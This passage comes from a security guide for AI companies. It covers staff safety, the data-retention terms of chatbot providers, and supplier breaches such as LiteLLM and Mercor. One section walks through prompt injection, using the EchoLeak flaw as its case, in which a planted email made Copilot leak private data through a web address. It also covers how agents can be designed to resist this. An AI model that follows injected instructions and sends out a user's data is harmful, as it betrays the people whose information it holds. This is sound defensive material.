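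Calendars can also reveal too much about sensitive meetings, for which colleagues should see only that a person is busy, not the subject, guests or room. An internal AI assistant should use only the calendar details that the person asking can already see. This might have stopped the assistant from telling the engineer where the company met external partners, though he could still have watched which way visitors went from reception. Hiding every meeting would make it hard for colleagues to find each other, so the restriction should cover only some rooms and some people.

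Suspicious questions about meeting rooms would be harder to spot and act on. If 4,000 employees use the assistant and 2% of them ask about rooms for outside guests in a given month, an alert on such questions would flag 80 people, nearly all of them trying to organise a meeting. A log of the questions becomes much more useful once staff have found a recording device in a room, because the security team can then look for someone who asked about that room and had no reason to use it.

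### Laptops outside the office

People were worrying about AI researchers working in cafés well before the D'iu case. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) interviewed the heads of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American agencies and had spoken to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other laboratories. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, described staff taking laptops to the nearest Starbucks and "just hacking away on them". Gladstone would not link its findings to particular laboratories, to protect its sources. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment.

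Harris's remark does not show how many people did this or what was on their screens. It is also more than two years old, so it is not evidence of how the laboratories work now. But it describes the same opportunity that D'iu allegedly used in 2026 against another company's staff, at a branch of the same coffee chain.

A privacy filter, a sheet that darkens a screen when viewed from the side, would have spoiled some of the photographs D'iu is accused of taking. It does little against a camera directly behind the user, so staff should also sit with their backs to a wall. D'iu's handlers allegedly asked him to identify employees as well as photograph their laptops. Removing badges and company stickers would make employees harder to identify, although those who are regular customers near their office would still be easy to recognise.

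The more dependable rule is never to open unreleased research, model code or customer data in public. The company can enforce part of this by letting laptops reach its most sensitive systems only from the office. Researchers will object if they have to drive in at midnight to restart a failed experiment, so the company may need a secure way for them to do a few urgent tasks from home. It should also ask why people work in cafés. If the office is too noisy, adding quiet rooms may do more good than reminding people of the rule again.

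The company can protect against the Wi-Fi equipment, which a filter would not have stopped, by setting work laptops to encrypt all their traffic and to refuse unknown networks unless the user chooses one. Equipment at the next table could then detect the laptop but should not be able to read what it sends. Personal phones remain exposed, so an employee who opens a confidential file on one in a café could undo much of this protection. Laptops that their users have not updated also remain exposed.

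Travel raises the same problem for longer, because a laptop may spend hours in a hotel room or in the hands of a border officer. Neither of the two cases involved a business trip, so we can't use them to judge how often this happens. A cautious company lends staff a travel laptop that contains only the documents for the trip and has no saved access to research systems, then erases it afterwards. A thief would then get only the trip documents instead of years of email. The traveller can still reveal secrets in conversation, or expose an important account by logging in to it from the travel laptop. The company also has to make borrowing quick, or staff will be tempted to take their usual laptops.

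### Homes, journeys and threatened staff

D'iu allegedly searched the internet for employees' home addresses. A company can pay a service to remove its staff's addresses from people-search websites, and repeat the requests when the addresses reappear. It can also leave home towns and family details out of published biographies. Employees can avoid posting photographs of their house or their children's school. These steps might have slowed D'iu's own searches, but his handlers also sent him profiles that already included addresses. Removing an address gains time but can't guarantee secrecy, because anyone can follow an employee's car home from the office.

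The company should offer this help to everyone who works on sensitive projects, and to their families. Executives may already have bodyguards and a gate, but the woman in the Palantir case was alone in her car. Relatives should know that a stranger at the door may just be trying to find out who lives there. If someone brings food they didn't order, they can say so without opening the door or giving a name.

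Palantir's security cameras had recorded D'iu's rented car outside the office on the days before the pursuit, and the footage may show him trying to follow two other employees. A guard who had noticed the same car waiting day after day could have warned staff before 3 September. Such a pattern is easier to see afterwards, because taxi drivers and people picking up their partners also wait in cars near offices. A guard should note a car that keeps returning and ask the police to check it, rather than confront the driver. These notes won't help guards recognise the driver's next car if he rents a different one, as D'iu allegedly did.

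The woman's response is a good model for other staff. Someone who thinks a car is following them should not drive home, because that would give away their address. They should call the emergency number and head for a police station or another busy, staffed place. Once they are safe, they should call the company's security team, which needs to answer at any hour and should not demand proof. Most such calls will probably be about a driver who was going the same way, but missing a real case would do much more harm than answering a false alarm.

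Support has to continue after the first police visit. D'iu's story about wanting a date could easily have led the company to treat the incident as one man's harassment of one woman, unconnected to its other staff. Investigators say he came back and carried on. An employer can offer the threatened person a driver, different working hours, better locks, a few weeks in a hotel, paid leave, counselling and someone to deal with the police for them. It should also warn colleagues who might be on the same list, after asking the police whether a warning would harm the investigation. These measures could cost tens of thousands of dollars per person, which a large laboratory can afford more easily than a start-up.

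When an employee is frightened because a stranger has followed them, managers should let the employee choose whether to stay on a sensitive project. An employee who wants to move should be able to do so without losing pay or a promotion. If the company automatically removed anyone who was followed, outsiders could easily force people off its most important projects.

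## Preventing accidental disclosure through chatbots and AI agents

Even careful employees may paste a confidential file into a chatbot, because it can save hours of work and the conversation feels private with nobody else in it. But the file goes to another company's computers, and that company sets the rules on how long it is kept and who may read it. Pasting work information into a service that the employer has not cleared for it is unapproved AI use. An AI agent, a program that can read mail, open files and take actions for its user, can also disclose information when its user has done nothing wrong.

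### Where a pasted document goes

The contractor in the earlier example pasted a forty-page account of how a company trained its latest model into a personal chatbot subscription to summarise it. Suppose the chatbot was ChatGPT. OpenAI stores users' content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and around the world. The chat stays in the contractor's account until the contractor deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from view at once and is removed from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, unless OpenAI must keep it for security or legal reasons or has already separated it from the account. If the contractor uploaded the document as a file, ChatGPT may have saved a second copy in a file library, and deleting the chat does not always delete that copy.

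People may read the chat too. OpenAI lets a limited number of its staff and service providers see content when investigating abuse, helping a user, handling a legal matter or, unless the user has opted out, improving its models. Google also has people review some conversations with its Gemini chatbot, though according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, it disconnects a chat from the user's account before an outside reviewer sees it. This protects the employer less than the contractor, because the document probably names the model it describes. A reviewer is unlikely to read any particular chat, but both companies warn users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

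The contractor might send a colleague a link to the chat instead of copying the summary. Anyone who obtains the link can read the conversation. In the summer of 2025, shared ChatGPT conversations began appearing in Google's search results. Their owners had ticked a box that let search engines find them, apparently often without understanding what it did. OpenAI soon removed the option and worked to get the pages out of search results, but it could not delete copies that other people had already saved.

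Some users also connect a chatbot to their mailbox or cloud storage, and it can then fetch documents that nobody pasted into the chat. Disconnecting these apps stops future access, but OpenAI warns that material the chatbot has already used remains in the conversation until the user deletes it.

A thief who takes over the account gets everything stored in it, often with the user's explanation of what each document is for. The contractor's work account may need a hardware login key, while the personal one may have only a password that the contractor also uses elsewhere. When the contract ends, the employer can close the work account but not the personal one, so the contractor still has the document. The provider can also expose data by mistake. In March 2023, a bug briefly showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations.

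Courts can prevent a provider from deleting chats. The New York Times and other plaintiffs are suing OpenAI, and in 2025 they obtained an order that made it preserve chats it would otherwise have erased. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists those affected: users of the personal plans, customers of ChatGPT Team (a business plan for smaller organisations), and most developers who used OpenAI's programming interface (API). The order did not affect Enterprise and Edu customers, or developers whose contracts kept OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still holds some data from April to September 2025 under restricted access. If the contractor had deleted the document in June 2025, it would have disappeared from the screen, but OpenAI would have kept a copy in its legal archive.

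A separate order, which a district judge upheld in January 2026, requires OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million older chats with identifying details removed. Removing those details does little to protect a document whose contents are secret. Criminal investigators also use chat records, as the FBI has done in its case against the OpenAI engineer.

### What the main providers' terms say

Business accounts differ from personal ones mainly in who may use the text of a chat and who controls it, and they do not always delete it sooner. The table gives the usual terms for an ordinary saved chat in late 2026.

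| Account | How long the provider stores a chat | Use for training |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Until the user deletes it | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise | Until the user deletes it; Enterprise owners can set a limit of 90 days or more | Not by default |
| Gemini, personal | 18 months; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Yes, unless the user turns off "Keep Activity" |
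| Gemini app, business | 18 months; administrators can choose 3 or 36 months | Not without the customer's permission |
| Claude, personal | Until the user deletes it | If the user allows it |
| Claude, business | Until the user deletes it; Enterprise owners can set a limit | Not without the customer's permission |

The exceptions matter more than these periods. If a human reviewer has read a personal Gemini chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Google normally keeps a chat for only 72 hours if the user turned "Keep Activity" off beforehand. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that chats from users who allow training may stay in its training systems for up to five years, without the user's identity. Anthropic also keeps a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as breaking its usage rules.

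Pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button can also make the provider keep a chat for longer. Anthropic keeps the data that goes with such feedback for five years, and its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same period for business customers. For personal Gemini accounts, feedback can include the last 24 hours of the user's chats. An employee who uses the button to complain about a bad summary may not realise how much they are sharing or how long it may be kept, so a company should switch the buttons off where it can and otherwise explain to staff what they do.

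Google promises business customers that nobody will review their content, or use it to train models outside their organisation, without permission. OpenAI does not train on business data by default either. But OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025) notes that the company saves business chats indefinitely unless users delete them or an Enterprise owner sets a limit, which must be at least 90 days. An employee who moves from a personal Gemini account with activity turned off to ChatGPT Enterprise therefore gets a stronger promise about how the provider will use their text, but the provider stores it for much longer.

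The employer can usually see more in a business account as well. Microsoft logs the prompts that staff type into its Copilot Chat, and the employer's IT administrators can search them. These logs help to establish what somebody pasted, but they also contain half-finished ideas and awkward questions that would interest an intruder. Anthropic keeps transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines, which the employer can retrieve for compliance purposes. It keeps them for six years by default, so a company that has never checked this setting may be storing far more than it realises.

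Some business customers buy "zero data retention", under which the provider does not store prompts or answers after replying. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that its standard arrangement covers software that calls its models through the API, but not the Claude chat interface that staff on Team and Enterprise plans use. It also excludes some API features, such as stored files and connections to outside services. Anthropic advises customers not to rely on the API to block these features, so an engineer could use one that isn't covered without seeing a warning.

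Anthropic's most capable models are a further exception. Since June 2026, the company has required data from them to be stored for 30 days, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Someone trying to get around a model's safeguards might send hundreds of slight variations of one question, each harmless-looking by itself. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds that no employee can read the stored text by default, and that a tamper-proof log records each time an approved reviewer opens it.

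Microsoft limited its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, Reuters reported in June, citing The Verge. Anthropic eased the rule in September after talking to more than 100 business customers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes a new system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models released in November, still lists 30-day retention as the default, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers until the new system reaches them.

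A buyer should therefore ask about the particular model, plan and feature that staff will use, and ask again when a new model comes out. All these terms are also promises, which give a customer grounds to complain if the provider breaks them but can't stop a thief from reading whatever the provider has stored.

### Samsung, CISA and the AI companies themselves

In spring 2023, within weeks of Samsung's semiconductor division allowing ChatGPT, engineers there had reportedly pasted in source code to look for errors and used it to turn a recording of an internal meeting into minutes. They were trying to do their jobs faster, and nobody had tricked them. Samsung then banned ChatGPT and similar tools on its devices. OpenAI did not yet sell ChatGPT Enterprise, so the engineers could not have chosen the business terms that exist now.

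In January 2026, *Politico* reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were not classified but were marked "for official use only", according to TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026), which relays the story. CISA's parent department, Homeland Security, blocked ChatGPT for most employees and had its own chatbot, which kept what they typed inside federal networks. Unnamed officials said Gottumukkala had personally asked for an exception soon after he arrived.

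The officials said that the uploads set off several automated warnings in early August, and the department reviewed whether the uploads had done any harm. CISA confirmed that Gottumukkala had permission, and called his use "short-term and limited". It also told MeriTalk that the department's controls were in place, and that he last used ChatGPT in mid-July, before the reported warnings. Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him on 5 February to ask whether the reports were accurate, which documents he had uploaded and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove them. Three weeks later, the department moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). The timing does not show that the uploads were the reason, since there had been other disputes during his time at the agency.

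If the reports are right, the agency head's expertise did not prevent the error, and his rank helped cause it. An ordinary employee would have found the website blocked and probably used the approved chatbot. The agency head could ask for the block to be lifted, and his subordinates had to decide whether to refuse him. A company that grants a senior person such an exception should write down what it covers and when it ends, and set up a business account for it. The warnings seem to have worked as designed, but when a warning arrives after an upload, the security team can only learn what has already left.

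AI companies have made comparable mistakes when publishing files directly, by releasing more than they intended. Anthropic accidentally released the source code for Claude Code this way, which a lesson about chatbots would not have prevented. In July 2020, Microsoft AI researchers who were sharing training data on a public website posted a link that also opened 38 terabytes of private files, including backups of two employees' computers. The security company Wiz found and reported the link almost three years later, in June 2023. Companies can guard against such mistakes by listing exactly which files should go out, using a program to compare that list with the actual package before release, and having a second person open any public link from a computer outside the company to see what a stranger would see.

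Nobody knows how common unapproved AI use is among executives. In surveys by security vendors, many executives admit to it, sometimes more often than their staff do. But these vendors tend to sell tools that detect such use, and a survey may count asking a chatbot for a restaurant recommendation the same as pasting in a merger agreement. Respondents may also hide their use or not know which tools their employer has approved. A company can learn more from its own network records, which show how many work computers contact unapproved AI services, but not what anyone typed.

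### Whether pasted text reappears in other people's answers

TechRepublic's article mentions concern within the US government about how quickly sensitive material could spread through a service with 800 million users. A chatbot's weights stay the same while it answers, and the provider passes the contractor's text to the model only as part of the contractor's own conversation. The chatbot therefore does not learn a secret from one user and tell it to another the same day, as many people imagine. If the service has a memory feature, the text may come back in the contractor's later chats, but not in those of a competitor who asks about the same project.

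The text could reach other users through training, but this is slower and much less certain. The provider must be allowed to use the chat, select it, and then train and release a new model, which usually takes months. Even then, the text would be a tiny part of the training data. Models mostly learn general patterns from text that appears only once in their training data, and can rarely repeat it.

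Researchers have, however, got language models to reproduce passages of their training data word for word, including people's contact details. Larger models memorise more, and text that is repeated is much more likely to be memorised. If 300 employees each paste in the same confidential template, the model is more likely to memorise it than the contractor's document. The risk also rises when somebody already has the opening lines and asks the model to continue. A competitor who doesn't know the document exists would struggle to find it this way, and could not easily tell a real extract from an invented one.

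The risk is greatest when a company trains a model on its own confidential files, for example to answer staff questions. Training may repeat a small collection many times, and anyone who can use the model can try to extract the contents. The company should therefore give access only to people who are already allowed to read all the files. It should also keep passwords and access keys out of the training data, since even a short extract from those is useful to a thief.

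Nobody can cleanly remove a passage from a model that has learned it. Anthropic tells personal users that if they turn the training setting off, their earlier chats will remain in models it has already trained, so it is worth opting out before pasting anything. But a security team that worries only about training will miss more likely routes, such as a stolen account or a carelessly shared link, which can expose the whole document word for word.

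### How an agent can leak a file that nobody pasted

An outsider can sometimes make an agent leak information even when the user, unlike the contractor who pasted the document, has made no mistake. The outsider does this through prompt injection, which means placing text in a document, message or web page that an AI system wrongly follows as an instruction. This works because language models receive the user's request and the material they are working on as one stream of text, and do not reliably tell the two apart.

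In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, disguised as ordinary text. The employee did not have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could retrieve the email along with other documents, follow the instructions in it and put private information into a web address. The employee's browser would then contact that address automatically, sending the information to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no customers harmed by it.

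Phishing training would not have helped here, because the employee did not click on anything. Ordinary file permissions would not have stopped the attack either. Google assures business customers that Gemini can open only documents its user may open, which prevents a curious colleague from using it to read the payroll files. But an injected instruction runs with the victim's permissions, so the attacker can potentially reach anything the victim can, and an assistant with access to the chief executive's mail is a far better target than a new recruit.

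This attack works only if the agent reads something an outsider wrote, has access to something private, and can send information out. A company can make an agent much safer by removing any one of these. An agent that sorts support requests from the public does not need to see research files. If an agent works on research files, the company can prevent it from opening web pages or writing to anyone outside. Even opening a web page can leak information, because the address the agent requests can contain private information, and the site's owner receives that address and may record it.

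Google's business version of Gemini applies this idea to documents that outsiders can see. By default, it doesn't draw on the organisation's mail and other files when helping to write such a document, although the user can change this. Google also checks for malicious instructions before Gemini takes an action, and can leave out the suspicious text or block the action. These checks are useful, but attackers can keep rewording an instruction until it gets through, so valuable files need other protection too.

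Many companies also have the agent ask its user before it sends a message or shares a file. This works if the agent rarely asks. Someone who gets 50 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them, so the agent should be free to do harmless things, like drafting a reply, and ask only when information is about to leave the company. The request should show the recipient and the exact text, since a request that says only "Send the summary?" would not reveal that the summary contains a password.

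Staff should connect work accounts only to agents that their employer has approved. If an employee lets a personal agent log in to a work system, the employer's settings for its own agents don't cover it. Google's notice for personal Gemini accounts lists browser cookies that keep a user logged in to websites among the data Google collects.

### Bans, approved accounts and filters

Even a small risk per prompt adds up across a company. For example, if 2,000 employees each send 20 prompts a day, the company sends 40,000 prompts a day. If 1% of them contain something sensitive, that makes 400 sensitive prompts every working day, or about 100,000 a year. If one sensitive prompt in 100,000 led to serious harm, the company could expect about one such incident a year.

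A chatbot ban can leave more sensitive prompts on personal accounts than offering a good business account would. Suppose staff would otherwise send 400 sensitive prompts a day, and a ban stops four-fifths of all use. The remaining 80 go through personal accounts, often on personal phones, where the company cannot see them, and the staff involved have a reason to hide their mistakes. If the company instead offers a good business account that attracts 95% of use, only 20 sensitive prompts a day go elsewhere. The other 380 go to a provider whose contract limits what it may do with them.

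The business account is usually the better choice, but this depends on the provider, which may be a direct competitor of the AI company. Even if the competitor keeps every promise, its systems will hold the company's research questions, which a breach or court order could expose. The company can avoid this by giving staff its own models for most work. It can also ban services it does not trust. Microsoft does not let its employees use the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and its president, Brad Smith, gave data security as one reason, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*. Staff will find such a ban much easier to follow if they have something equally good to use.

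Banning specific kinds of material from chatbots works better than banning chatbots altogether. A company could forbid staff to put model weights, access keys, unreleased training methods or customers' confidential files into any outside service, and give an example of each. The same policy should name the approved tool for each kind of work, so that a contractor working late to meet a deadline can check it immediately rather than submit a form and wait a week.

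Data loss prevention filters check text before it leaves a work computer. If employees send 40,000 prompts a day and 400 are sensitive, a filter that catches 90% of the sensitive prompts and wrongly flags 2% of the others would catch 360, miss 40 and flag 792 harmless ones. A security team could not investigate all 1,152 alerts each day. The filter should therefore show most warnings only to the employee, who can correct a mistake immediately, and block only what it can recognise with confidence, such as access keys, which it can identify by their format, and text that matches passages from the company's few dozen most secret documents. A filter on a work laptop will not detect an employee photographing the screen and uploading the picture from a phone.

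Deleting chats early limits what a thief, a court or a careless administrator can obtain later. It doesn't prevent leaks while the chats still exist, and it makes investigations harder. If a company deletes its chats after a month and discovers a suspicious agent after two, it may never find out what the agent sent. Anthropic told customers that some of the misuse it had seen involved stolen business credentials, which it found hard to detect without monitoring. A reasonable compromise is to delete the text of chats after about 90 days, the shortest limit that ChatGPT Enterprise allows, and to keep records of who used which tool and which files an agent opened for longer.

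For the most sensitive work, the company can run a model on its own computers, so that the text never reaches an outside provider. The company has to pay for chips and maintenance staff, and a model whose weights anyone can download may be weaker than the best commercial ones. If it is much weaker, staff will be tempted to go back to the tool they prefer. A local model can still follow an injected instruction, and its chat records can attract a dishonest insider. The model still needs limits on what it can open and where it can send information.

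For most AI companies, the best arrangement is probably a business account or in-house model for everyday work, filters on work computers, and a local system without internet access for training methods and similar secrets. The company should choose the tools together with the people who will use them. If asked, researchers will say when the approved chatbot is slow or refuses too many requests, and the security team can fix the problem before researchers turn to their own accounts.

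### After a mistaken upload

Someone who realises that they have pasted something into a chatbot that they shouldn't have should tell the security team the same day, and the promise of no penalty for honest mistakes should apply too. If the text contained a password or access key, the team should replace it immediately, because deleting the chat won't make the exposed one safe. The employee should note what they uploaded, then cancel any shared links and delete both the chat and any copy of the upload in the service's file library. If investigators or a court may need the chat, the company's lawyers should decide whether to save a copy before the employee deletes it.

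The team should then check the account's training setting, whether the employee pressed a feedback button and which apps the account can reach. For a serious disclosure, the company can ask the provider to remove the material sooner and to confirm whether anyone has opened it. The provider may refuse, particularly if an employer is asking about a personal account, so the employee may have to make the request. The security team should also ask why the employee used that service. If the approved tool could not open a forty-page file, for example, other people have probably had the same problem and solved it the same way.

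## Limiting what suppliers and business software expose

Besides chatbot providers, other outside businesses hold an AI company's information, including those that label its training data, count visitors to its website, run its payroll or carry its internal messages. A thief who breaks into one of them can take the company's secrets without entering its systems, so its security team may see nothing unusual.

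### What suppliers hold

Data-labelling firms hire people to write, rate and correct the examples that a model learns from, so they have to see some of the AI company's work. *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, investor research from Sacra, lists material that AI companies give these firms, including unreleased model outputs, safety data, grading criteria and product roadmaps. A competitor who read the grading criteria would learn what the AI company wants its next model to be good at.

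Analytics services record who uses a product, sometimes with names and email addresses. Personnel software holds salaries, home addresses and bank details, and a messaging service holds years of conversations between colleagues. Open-source packages are free pieces of code that programmers build into their own software. A company sends no information to a package's author, but the code runs on the company's machines and can often read the passwords and access keys stored there.

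Even without a break-in, a supplier can become a risk if a rival buys a stake in it. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling firm that also worked for Meta's rivals. OpenAI was soon winding down its work with Scale (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year but also pulled back, according to Sacra. These departures do not show that Meta saw anyone's data. But a company should know who owns each of its suppliers, and its contracts should let it leave and take back its data if a supplier's ownership changes.

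### The attack on LiteLLM

In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source package that connects software to AI services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports that, according to LiteLLM's developers, the hackers may have taken over a user's account on PyPI, a public site for sharing code, and used it to publish the malicious versions. The code searched any system that installed it for passwords and access keys and sent them to the hackers.

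Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers link the attack to a group called TeamPCP and that LiteLLM removed the code within hours. Even those few hours mattered, because programmers and automated systems download LiteLLM nearly 95 million times a month, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. That is about 130,000 downloads an hour, although many are repeats by the same systems and not all fetch the newest version. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that the attack affected over 2,500 organisations. Many of them may have had keys exposed without losing any files.

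LiteLLM was probably not the group's first target. *AI recruiting biz Mercor says it was 'one of thousands' hit* states that TeamPCP had compromised Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws, in February. This source is a machine-made news summary and therefore weak, but it fits the title of a report on the campaign by the security training institute SANS (2026), "When the Security Scanner Became the Weapon". Security scanners are useful to attackers because companies let them read so much.

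Other hackers were attacking the industry's software around the same time. *AISN #71*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that Google attributed one of the largest attacks to a group linked to North Korea. That attribution does not apply to LiteLLM.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor pays doctors, lawyers, writers and other experts to produce training data for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It was the first organisation to confirm publicly that it had been breached through the LiteLLM attack, according to SANS. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, states that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. The malicious code was available for only hours, so the intruder probably kept using stolen keys after the code was gone. A company that finds a bad package therefore has to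 delete it and replace every key it could have read.

Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. It is unclear how the gang got the data, though Nolan notes that researchers at the security company Wiz believed TeamPCP had begun working with the gang. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a law firm's page about a lawsuit against Mercor, breaks the data down into about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data, and three terabytes of video and identity checks, including interviews and government documents. The complaint takes these figures from press reports, so it does not independently confirm the gang's claims, and a gang with data to sell has a reason to exaggerate.

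In June, after its investigation ended, Mercor (2026) said the intruder had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and no employee data. That subset could still be a lot of people. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) had reported a class action covering more than 40,000 people, which would be less than 1% of the experts.

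Mercor also said the breach had a very limited effect on customers' information, because many customers have the experts work on the customers' own platforms. This is plausible, but it does not apply to every customer, and Mercor gave each customer its findings privately. The AI companies disclosed little. OpenAI said the breach did not affect its users' data and that it was checking whether its proprietary datasets had been exposed, according to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach*. Anthropic also investigated.

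Meta paused its work with Mercor, then ended it after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us", which is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that by July Mercor was seeking a valuation of $20 billion, twice its earlier one. A supplier can evidently lose a big customer over a breach and keep growing, so buyers should write their security requirements into the contract rather than rely on the supplier's fear of bad publicity.

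One unnamed person told reporters that Mercor had paid a ransom. If it did, it could not be sure that the hackers had deleted every copy of the data.

The Mercor breach may also have helped outsiders reach Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most restricted models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a group reached it partly by using what the breach had revealed about how Anthropic organises its systems. Using a model is different from copying its weights, but if the report is right, the group was helped by information that nobody would think to mark secret.

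### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

On 26 October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic uses for administration, sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral's draft report, which *The Washington Post* reviewed, lists pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages among what the agents reached. Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Neither company has named the suppliers.

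Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had got into a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said the researchers had seen business contact details and some basic account records, but no user conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Anthropic also said the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into its software directly (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). The 12-hour figure therefore leaves out part of the effort. The more useful finding for other companies is that the same researchers failed against Anthropic's own software but succeeded through its suppliers' software.

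Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the rules of its programme for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, by not disclosing everything it did, and of exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral replies that it looked at as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. Both companies have something to gain from their version. Cathedral sells security, and one of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic while working at the Pentagon. Anthropic was applying to sell shares to the public that month. An outside investigator with both companies' logs could settle how much data the agents opened.

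Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It is unclear how much the monitoring missed. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws. The article also reports that Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, considers connecting outside applications to company systems an enormous problem for everyone.

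### How salaries and messages help an outsider

A list of salaries could be useful to a recruiter for a foreign intelligence service, even though nobody can run a model with it. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, of whom 40 can open the documents that describe its training methods. An outsider who approached one employee at random would have a 2% chance of picking one of the 40, but an outsider who could read the company's internal messages could probably identify most of them.

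The other records help the outsider choose among the 40. Salary data shows who earns much less than a colleague in the same job, and messages may show who has just lost a promotion or has a sick parent. One of these people might hear from a headhunter offering slightly more than their current pay. Another might get a call from someone claiming to work for a supplier, who mentions Tuesday's meeting and the project's internal name. Either approach could be more convincing than the personalized emails in the phishing studies described earlier, which used only public information.

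CAIS warns that the stolen identity records could also help someone impersonate Mercor's experts, who may see unreleased models in their work. Mercor says it has no evidence that anyone has used the data fraudulently. The data will stay useful for years, because people can't change their face or employment history the way they can change a stolen password.

After a breach like this, the company should tell each employee which of their records leaked. A researcher who knows that outsiders have seen their salary will be less impressed by a stranger who knows it too. The help desk's rule of calling people back also matters more, because an impostor may now know a manager's name or an employee number.

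### Reviewing suppliers

The review starts with a list of suppliers and what each one holds. The finance department's payment records won't include free applications or open-source packages, so the IT team has to list those separately. Each entry should state what the supplier stores, which systems it can reach, who owns it and which other suppliers it relies on. For example, Mercor relied on LiteLLM, so a flaw in LiteLLM exposed Mercor's customers whether or not they used it themselves.

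Sharing sensitive data with fewer suppliers makes a breach much less likely. If a company has 200 suppliers holding sensitive data and each has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is about 87%. With 60 suppliers, it falls to about 45%. These figures are right only if breaches happen independently. The LiteLLM case shows that they don't always, so a company should be ready for several suppliers to report a breach in the same week.

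The remaining suppliers can usually do their work with less information. An analytics service can count users by random numbers instead of names. A labelling firm can receive its tasks in mixed batches, without the project's name or purpose. Having the labellers work on the company's own platform may also help, as it reportedly did for many of Mercor's customers. But the company then has to build and run that platform, and keep it separate from its research systems because the labellers have accounts on it.

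Companies should keep staff data and research data with different suppliers, or at least in accounts with different administrators. Otherwise a single break-in can expose both the secret research and the names of the people who know about it. The two often mix in meeting software, since a transcript records the research and the name of everyone who discussed it. The simplest remedy is to turn transcription off when people discuss unreleased models. Separate suppliers cost more than one product that does everything, and are less convenient for staff.

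A company can wait a week before installing a new version of an open-source package. That would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM code, which was gone within hours. Urgent security fixes need an exception, since waiting leaves a known flaw unfixed. Keys that expire after an hour also limit the damage if they are stolen, because the thief has little time to use them. Mercor says it now audits all its outside packages and replaces its keys regularly.

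Contracts should set deadlines for reporting a breach. A supplier could have 24 hours from its first serious suspicion to call a number that is staffed day and night, and another week to list the systems and keys involved. Mercor emailed its experts about an incident in early April, but it did not tell them which of their data the intruder had taken until 25 June, 87 days after the access ended. Identifying the stolen data takes time, but a customer who knows about a breach can replace keys and warn staff in the meantime. Short deadlines will cause some false alarms, and they won't help with a breach that the supplier hasn't noticed. The contract should also entitle the customer to the technical findings, because a supplier's notices can contain errors. Even Mercor's final letter wrongly describes LiteLLM as a code scanning tool.

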